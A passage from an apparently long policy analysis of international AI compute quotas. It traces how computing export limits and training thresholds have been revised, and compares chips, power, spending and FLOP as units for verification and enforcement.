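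The parties could combine the three methods by scheduling automatic cuts, using monitored runs to check whether the rate is right, and letting a panel change that rate. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should be able to adjust even a threshold that changes by rule. The parties would still have to decide what happens when the panel cannot agree. If only a new decision can lower the quota, it keeps loosening during a deadlock. If the scheduled cuts continue unless the panel stops them, the quota keeps tightening, and the parties who want more compute have to make the case for change.

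## How governments have revised computing limits so far

No government has kept a compute quota in force long enough to revise it. The closest precedents are American export limits on fast computers, which officials revised many times from the early 1990s on, and the training-compute thresholds of the past few years. The export limits are better evidence of how often a quota would need revising, because chips were improving then about as fast as AI chips are now.

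### Fast computers, 1992 to 2002

The United States restricted exports of computers that could help a buyer design weapons or simulate nuclear tests. It rated each machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and an exporter needed a licence for any machine above the limit for the buyer's country. The limits did not restrict how many computers a country could buy.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, reports that the Commerce Department's first limit was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and rose to 1,500 in 1994. The United States and Japan had coordinated their controls since 1984, but when the United States raised the shared limit to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

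The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 3 contained countries the United States considered possible security risks, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. The table shows the fastest computer a civilian buyer in Tier 3 could get without a licence.

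| Limit in force from | MTOPS | Months since the last change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | | |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 42 | 1.8× |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 7 | 1.6× |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 7 | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3 | 3.0× |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 13 | 2.2× |

The limit rose five times in just over six years, or once every 14.7 months on average. It grew 27-fold in total, or 1.7-fold a year. Individual processors improved a little more slowly. Intel's 386 of 1985 was rated at about 6 MTOPS and its Itanium of 2001 at about 6,500, a gain of roughly 1.55-fold a year. The limit could rise faster than the performance of single chips because ordinary servers came to contain more of them. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a popular server with 32 Itaniums reached 190,000 MTOPS by 2002.

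The average includes one very long gap between revisions. Officials designed the 1996 limit to last 18 to 24 months, but it lasted 42. Chips improving 1.55-fold a year would have become 4.7 times as fast in that time, yet the next increase in the limit was only 1.8-fold. In July 1999 the administration promised to review the limits every six months. Three more increases followed within 18 months of the August increase.

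If algorithms improve threefold a year, a chip quota needs revising every 17.6 months with a tenfold tolerance and every 5.3 months with a twofold tolerance. The average interval would be short enough for the tenfold tolerance, but the 42-month gap would be too long. Only the increases between August 1999 and January 2001, which came every 5.8 months, were nearly frequent enough for the twofold tolerance.

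### Waiting periods and forgotten numbers

Congress slowed some of these revisions. A defence law enacted in November 1997 required exporters to notify the government before selling Tier 3 countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The President could raise that notification level, but the change took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress.

The waiting period for new notification levels made one US level out of date before it took effect. President Clinton announced the level, 28,000 MTOPS, in August 2000, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) scheduled it for 26 February 2001. By then the separate licence limit had risen to 85,000. Congress had meanwhile cut the waiting period to 60 days, so the bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the notification level to 85,000 on 20 March, 22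 days after the 28,000 level took effect.

Officials also had to change the same number in many places, and missed one. A provision on licences for states that the United States accused of supporting terrorism used a level of 500 MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed it in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) and admitted that officials had repeatedly overlooked it in earlier updates. Drafters of a quota could avoid this by stating the number once and having every other clause refer to it.

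One useful practice was to announce the likely next change in advance. In *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the Bureau of Export Administration raised the limit for Tier 2, a group of lower-risk countries, to 20,000 MTOPS and predicted that it would rise to between 32,000 and 36,000 in six months. The limit rose to 33,000 about seven months later. The forecast let exporters plan for the change and gave officials a specific range to confirm or reject.

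### Why every revision went up

Officials raised the limits mainly because buyers could get comparable computers elsewhere. In 1999 they judged that machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too common to control. In 2001 they also pointed to buyers who exceeded the limit by linking many personal computers that were each below it. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which put many of them above the 1996 limit.

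Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office, objected to this reasoning. It found that the administration had based its decisions on what was for sale and had not clearly identified the security interests that each level protected. No law or regulation defined "widely available" or "controllable". Industry, by contrast, complained that the limits cost American firms sales without keeping fast computers from anyone. In January 2001 Clinton supported ending the controls but kept them because the 1997 law required them. The House voted 217 to 207 in 2003 against repealing that part of the law.

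This record applies only partly to quotas. Faster chips bring more ordinary products above a limit on the speed of each exported computer, which builds pressure to raise the limit. Under a limit on the number of chips, faster chips let the owner do more, which is a reason to lower it. The American record therefore shows how quickly officials can loosen a limit when exporters want them to, whereas tightening one would mean overcoming opposition from the same companies.

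### Changing the unit in 2006

The United States eventually changed the unit as well. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which multimedia features had made common in cheap processors, so it overstated a computer's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also treated clusters of cheap processors much like vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and which officials considered more important for weapons work.

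The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others, and states the result in weighted trillions of operations per second. Officials set the limit at 0.75, so an ordinary cluster could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence, while a vector machine could reach only 0.83 trillion. They chose 0.75 partly to free widely sold systems from licensing, so the revision changed the level of control as well as the unit.

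Officials rejected alternatives similar to those now under discussion for AI. One would have counted processors, and others would have added the speed of memory or of the connections between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that all of them raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

The chosen measure would have suited AI badly, because a limit on 64-bit speed alone would have missed most of the growth in AI computing. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's datacenter chips has doubled only every 2.1 to 3.8 years, because Nvidia gave 64-bit circuits lower priority as AI came to dominate its business. TPP, the measure in current chip rules, again counts calculations on shorter numbers.

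Revisions also slowed once they depended on an international agreement. The United States had agreed the new measure with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states at the time that coordinates export controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses. Members agree changes at a meeting each December, and each government must then write them into its own law. That took the United States a year for the 2002 agreement and about four months for the 2005 one. An increase agreed in December 2009 took longer than either, and the President's report on it did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

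Further increases followed in 2012, after the group's 2013 meeting, and in a September 2016 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016). There were four increases in a little over ten years, an average of one every 31 months. Parties to a quota would have to go through the same two steps unless the treaty let a shared body change the number directly.

### AI chips and the Diffusion Framework

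In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions with slower connections, including the H800, which the rule didn't cover. A year later the government dropped the connection test, a rare example of tightening a computing limit. However, it did so to close a loophole, and it was restricting a rival, which is politically easier than cutting the computing power of its own companies.

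The current rules restrict chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones with high performance for their area. Because the 4,800 threshold has stayed fixed while the best chips have improved, the gap between the best chips and those China can buy has grown. The H100 has about seven times the TPP of Nvidia's H20, which fits under the limit, and Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's lead over the H20 at 23.6×.

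The United States has come closest to a compute quota with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced on 13 January 2025. Close allies could buy chips freely, while China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none. Most other countries received an allocation for 2025 to 2027. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, puts it at 790 million TPP per country, after which officials would refuse licences by default.

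At the H100's rating of 15,840, that is just under 50,000 chips, which matches the cap reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. India received the same allocation as much smaller countries. A government could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States. Companies that met security standards could apply for separate allocations, which rose in steps to about 320,000 advanced chips. Purchases of up to about 1,700 chips a year for each buyer did not count toward the cap.

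Writing the allocation in TPP removed most of the effect of faster chips, but the framework did not adjust for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, chips totaling the full 790 million TPP would have provided 27 times as much effective compute at the end of 2027 as at the start of 2025.

A new president took office a week after the framework was announced. On 12 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, three days before most of its requirements were due to apply. There is therefore no record of how officials would have revised the allocations. A quota that depends on a rule issued by one administration alone could also disappear long before its first scheduled revision.

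### A limit set as a share of sales

The United States then loosened its policy on chips for China. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change would reduce the gap between the best chip and the best chip China may buy from 23.6× to 3.54×. The 3.54× figure compares the B300 with the H200.

Under a January 2026 rule, officials consider licences for such chips case by case if their TPP is below 21,000. The rule also caps the total TPP of each product shipped to China at half the total TPP of that product that American customers have received.

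A limit of this kind needs no revision timetable, because it changes with the market. Both sides of the ratio also refer to the same chip. But the limit controls only the balance between two countries. If American purchases of a chip triple, the amount that China may buy triples too. Two states that mainly feared each other might accept such a rule, but it would not limit the total amount of computing in the world.

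### Training thresholds and who may change them

The thresholds for training runs are too recent to have much of a revision record.

| Rule | Threshold | Has the number changed? | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | No | European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | No; revoked in January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce |
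| US Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | No; withdrawn in May 2025 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | No | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | $500 million in revenue, for developers of frontier models | Yes, before it took effect | State legislature |

The European Union has the most flexible arrangement. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission updates the threshold through a delegated act, which becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission can also classify a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. These exceptions let the Commission correct individual mistakes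 without changing the threshold.

The 2023 executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and required reports on computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule.

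In California, only the legislature can change the 10^26 figure, but the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. Its first recommendation is due by January 2027, about a year after the law took effect.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. In negotiations over the final law, the legislature and the governor replaced this spending test with a test of $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test exempts small developers however cheap computing becomes, and outsiders can often check revenue more easily than training costs. It also exempts a well-funded company that trains large models but has not yet sold anything.

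### The case for raising a threshold and the case for lowering it

Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a training threshold, but regulators have to deal with every model above it, and the growing number of such models is a reason to raise it. At the October 2026 rental price in the running example, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $19 million.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many AI models will exceed given levels of training compute. About 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90% confidence interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148).

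The forecast starts with the world's total computing for AI, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that developers use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. The largest model of each year takes between 5% and 50% of this training compute. To divide the rest, they rely on a regularity in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023:

share of compute used by models of size m or smaller = (m / M)^k,

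where M is the training compute of the year's largest model and k is between 0.9 and 1.1.

If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold range use 9%. The second group uses a tenth as much compute in total, but so does each of its models, so the two groups contain about the same number of models. When the largest run becomes ten times as large, a fixed threshold therefore covers one more group per year than it did before, which is why Kumar and Manning expect the number of newly covered models to increase each year.

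Recent counts are only a weak test of the forecast, because developers seldom publish their training compute and databases add models months after release. The first 30 models above 10^25 FLOP appeared at about 14 a year, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. Reaching 165 by the end of 2028 would take about 37 a year. One of the forecast's inputs may be somewhat high, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. But the data leave out many less prominent models, which makes the forecast too low.

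Kumar and Manning warn that the number of models European or American regulators must handle could differ from these totals. Some developers will release their models only in other countries, such as China. Companies that modify an existing model may also have duties, which would add to the total.

The two arguments lead to very different thresholds. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the Commission would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 FLOP to about 1.7×10^23 for it to represent the same capability at the end of 2028 as in April 2025. To keep the number of covered models at 30, it would instead have to raise the threshold above 10^26 FLOP, since the median forecast has 81 models above that level. The second threshold would be at least 580 times the first.

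A quota avoids part of this conflict, because it doesn't have to be raised when more developers can afford to exceed it. Those developers would still press for a higher limit, and the history of the export rules suggests that such pressure can work. Inspectors would also have more companies to watch.

### Thresholds that follow the largest model

Kumar and Manning's alternative is a threshold tied to the largest training run to date, like the one Heim and Koessler describe. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The number stays stable because each tenfold range of training compute contains about as many models as the next, which is also why the number grows under a fixed threshold.

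Regulators already use a relative test in one part of the AI Act's rules. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission does not have to update that fraction as models grow.

A relative threshold would appeal to a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but it needs a reliable figure for the largest run, which the developer may want to keep secret. The threshold also rises even if no one has judged larger models to be safer. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of it passes today's largest run after about 17 months. A developer could then train a model of that size, with better algorithms, without having to report it.

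## Choosing a unit: erosion, verification and combined limits

If algorithms improve threefold a year and the parties tolerate a doubling, quotas in any of the four units would need revising every 5.3 to 7.6 months, so erosion is only a modest reason to prefer one unit over another. The units differ far more in what an outsider can check, which matters because an authority can enforce a quota only if it can find out how much computing the owner has or uses.

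### What an outsider can check

New chips are easy to trace because so few companies can make them. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record chips at these factories, follow them to declared data centres, then count them there and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this last step as possible immediately if owners grant access.

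Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but located the buildings for only 15% of them, in a search limited to the largest sites. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million were in China and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further research could probably trace most of these. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as the running example allows.

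A large site's power use is hard to hide because the site needs permits, a grid connection or generators, and cooling equipment visible in satellite images. But electricity use does not show what a site computes. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW, and smelters and chip factories also run around the clock.

Spending is visible mainly in the owner's accounts. A company that makes its own chips sets their internal price, and smuggled chips may leave no financial records. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and five include monitoring of electricity use, but only two include financial intelligence.

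A training run's FLOP total is the hardest quantity to observe from outside. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run above the monitoring threshold must give the treaty body access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the treaty body can ask for copies of the model during training.

| Unit | Evidence from outside | Access inspectors need | Hardest thing to check |
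|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records | Entry to count chips | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Power | Permits, satellite images, utility records | Meters on site | Whether the load is AI |
| Spending | Some sales records | Accounts and internal prices | Chips made in-house or smuggled |
| Training FLOP | An upper bound from chips and power | Code, data, logs or sensors | What the chips computed |

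### The slowest unit to loosen needs the most access

A FLOP limit lasts longest between revisions, but inspectors need the most access to enforce it, and how much they need depends on where the limit is. Ten thousand H100s could perform at most 1.7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days, even using 8-bit numbers without pause. If the limit were above that figure and no run could last longer than 100 days, inspectors would only have to count the chips. At 40% utilisation on 16-bit numbers, the same chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, so inspectors enforcing that limit must know what the chips are working on.

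Heim and Koessler are optimistic about verifying compute use. A cloud company can measure how much computing a customer uses without seeing the customer's code or data. This works best when the cloud company has no stake in the result. The measurement is much weaker evidence when a developer owns its data centres, or when a state may be helping to conceal a training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check large-scale computing under agreements between rivals: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In a scheme that uses the sensors, the owner declares every job. To check these declarations, inspectors repeat parts of some jobs on computers they trust. They then use the power readings to estimate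 how much work the chips did in total. If the declared jobs do not add up to that total, the owner has to explain the difference.

Much of this technology does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect owners could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Scher and colleagues think secure monitoring inside chips is two to five years away, so their draft initially relies on on-site inspectors.

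Chip and power limits have a simple fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the parties can switch it off and verify that it stays off, but the owner then loses all the permitted uses too.

### How small a hidden site inspectors can find

Inspectors also have to find sites that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs large cooling plant that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

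That evidence comes from one open-source project. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the owners of the test sites were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined owner might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI data centres totalled about 30 GW in late 2025, so inspectors looking for a 10 MW site would be looking for about 1/3,000 of that total.

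The smallest site that inspectors can find determines which FLOP limits they can enforce. The table shows what a hidden cluster could do in a year at 40% utilisation.

| Hidden cluster | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2×10^26 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.2×10^25 |
| 100 H100s | 1.2×10^24 |
| 16 H100s | 2.0×10^23 |

Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit of about 10^26 FLOP with satellites alone. To enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to find clusters of about 80 H100s, so they would depend on chip records and informants.

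Better hardware makes this harder, because satellites detect heat and cooling equipment. If computation per watt grows 34% a year, then in four years a site just small enough to escape notice could exceed a FLOP limit three times as fast as it could today. Tracking new chips would prevent this, since a hidden site could then get few or none of them.

### Pairing a FLOP limit with a limit on speed

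The parties can reduce the need for access by combining two limits. A FLOP limit fixes the largest permitted run, and a limit on the speed of unmonitored clusters fixes how long a run above it would take:

time to exceed the limit = FLOP limit / cluster speed.

The largest unmonitored cluster in MIRI's draft is 16 H100-equivalents. At full 16-bit speed, it performs 16 × 9.9×10^14, or about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s, and would take 6.3×10^7 seconds, or about 730 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP.

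No real run keeps its chips fully busy, but 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation give the same speed as 16-bit numbers at full utilisation. With 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the run would take five years. Newer chips could shorten it even under the draft's definition, which caps TPP. Four B300s fit under the cap, and with 4-bit numbers at 50% utilisation they would pass 10^24 FLOP in 413 days.

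The Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that a 730-day run would be longer than any before it and might be discovered before it finished. It also concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Inspectors do not need to find clusters below the cap, but an undeclared cluster somewhat above it would be dangerous, since 100 H100s could finish the same run in 117 days.

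Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, also pair FLOP limits with speed limits. Dividing a FLOP limit by the matching speed limit gives the time needed to reach the FLOP limit at full permitted speed, which differs between the two proposals. Monitoring or licensing starts at the lower threshold.

| Proposal | Fastest cluster without monitoring or a licence | Time to reach the lower threshold | Time to reach the ban |
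|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | 116 days | 32 years |

Miotti's and Aguirre's margins look very large because their bans start at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's level. If 10^24 FLOP turned out to be the dangerous level, Miotti's largest unlicensed cluster would reach it in 116 days and Aguirre's in 12 days.

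Someone could also spread a run over several permitted clusters. Ten clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days if the slow connections between them didn't slow the training. MIRI's draft treats clusters that work together as one, but inspectors would have to discover that they were working together. *The Closing Window* suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce. If neither worked, the parties would have to lower the cluster limit.

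### Why the two limits need different revision dates

The time falls below 730 days if chips or algorithms improve. The table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need to match what 10^24 FLOP can do with today's methods. It assumes that chips become 1.6 times as fast each year and that owners always buy the newest.

| Cluster limit and algorithmic gain | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
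|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents, algorithms frozen | 730 days | 730 | 730 | 730 |
| 16 chips, algorithms frozen | 730 days | 456 | 285 | 111 |
| 16 H100-equivalents, 3× a year | 730 days | 243 | 81 | 9 |
| 16 chips, 3× a year | 730 days | 152 | 32 | 1.4 |

A cluster limit written as "16 chips" needs revising more often than the FLOP limit, so a single review date would not suit both. If the parties write the cluster limit in H100-equivalents, they can revise both limits on the same timetable, apart from one-off adjustments for new number formats. Lowering only the FLOP limit would not be enough, because an unmonitored cluster would reach the lower limit sooner.

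### Hooker's objection to fixed limits

All of this assumes that training compute predicts risk well enough to be worth limiting. Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that it does not, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker adds that nobody has been good at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that regulators have never justified the numbers they chose. Hooker therefore expects fixed thresholds to fail.

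The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, and part of the evidence is that small models have caught up with large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. These comparisons are weaker evidence about FLOP than they seem, because a small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one.

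Hooker's examples of loopholes apply more directly to a FLOP quota. A product may combine several models that are each under the limit, and a rule may not specify whether to add up their FLOP. A developer could escape the 2023 US order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data just under half of the total. One biological model exceeded that threshold sixfold but did not appear clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the objection. Hooker has since returned to the subject in *On the slow death of scaling*, which Dubach discusses in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026).

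Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which they see as a first filter before tests of the finished model. A filter has to be available before training, easy to calculate and hard to manipulate. A developer using the same methods cannot cut compute without losing capability, but it can design a model to do badly on a particular test. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, but Heim and Koessler expect this to happen gradually enough for regulators to adjust.

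This defence works well for reporting thresholds but less well for quotas, because a quota forbids the run and leaves no finished model to test. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by letting the treaty body exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology. But exemptions don't help when a dangerous model needs less compute than the limit allows.

Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a yearly ranking of models on several measures and scrutinizing the top 5% to 10% more closely. The ranking would give auditors a steady workload, but it cannot serve as a quota because developers would have to train the models before anyone could rank them.

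Switching to another unit would not answer Hooker's objection either. Chips, power and money are even less closely tied to capability than FLOP, and Hooker acknowledges that FLOP counts have the advantage of staying the same across hardware. The objection strengthens the case for combining limits, because much of Hooker's concern is about computing that developers use after training. Limits on chips or power restrict that computing, while a training limit does not.

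### Where lowering the limit stops working

The parties can lower their limits as algorithms improve, but not indefinitely. Four halvings would reduce MIRI's cluster limit to a single H100. To offset algorithmic progress, the parties would have to make that reduction within two and a half years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or within 14 months if they improve tenfold. Scher and colleagues already mention a possible cut to eight H100-equivalents.

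In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett writes that limits on compute will no longer work once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor ordinary computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

One H100 at full 16-bit speed would need 32 years for a 10^24 FLOP run. If a gaming card has a tenth of that speed, it would need 320 years today. The table gives rough estimates of when a new gaming card could get the same result in one year of continuous work.

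| Algorithmic gain per year | Cards get 1.6 times as fast each year | Cards stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.1 years from now | 2.5 years |
| 3× | 3.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 1.5× | 6.6 years | 14 years |
| 1.1× | 10 years | 61 years |
| 1× (frozen) | 12 years | never |

These dates are probably too early, because a gaming card has too little memory to train large models efficiently. They also refer to a level that MIRI considers safe with today's methods. If the dangerous level is 10^26 FLOP, the 3.7 years become 6.6. Nobody knows the dangerous level, so nobody can say how many more times the parties could usefully lower the limit.

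Enforcement would start to fail well before then. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as limits fall. Chip tracking should hold up better, because inspectors follow each chip regardless of the size of the cluster. But the analysis covers only specialised AI chips. Once gaming cards matter, inspectors would have to track products sold in shops.

A late revision could also make the training limit irrelevant. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and no one has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to control who could run it, which might mean monitoring even very small clusters.

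### If algorithmic progress slows

Limits would last much longer if a cap or a research ban slowed algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved by 1.1× a year, MIRI's cluster limit would take 29 years to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to one. The parties could then set limits in FLOP and H100-equivalents, revise them rarely and focus on inspection.

Verification would then get easier over time. If inspectors tracked all new chips, a hidden stock could not grow, and its chips would gradually wear out. Engineers would also have the years they need to build secure monitoring into new chips. Consumer hardware would remain a problem, because a gaming card could still match today's 10^24 FLOP run after about 12 years of hardware progress alone. MIRI's proposed restrictions on chip design would help only if they also covered gaming cards.

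However, the parties could not assume that progress would stay slow, even after several slow years. Another advance as large as the Transformer, which reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, would use up almost three of the four halvings at once.
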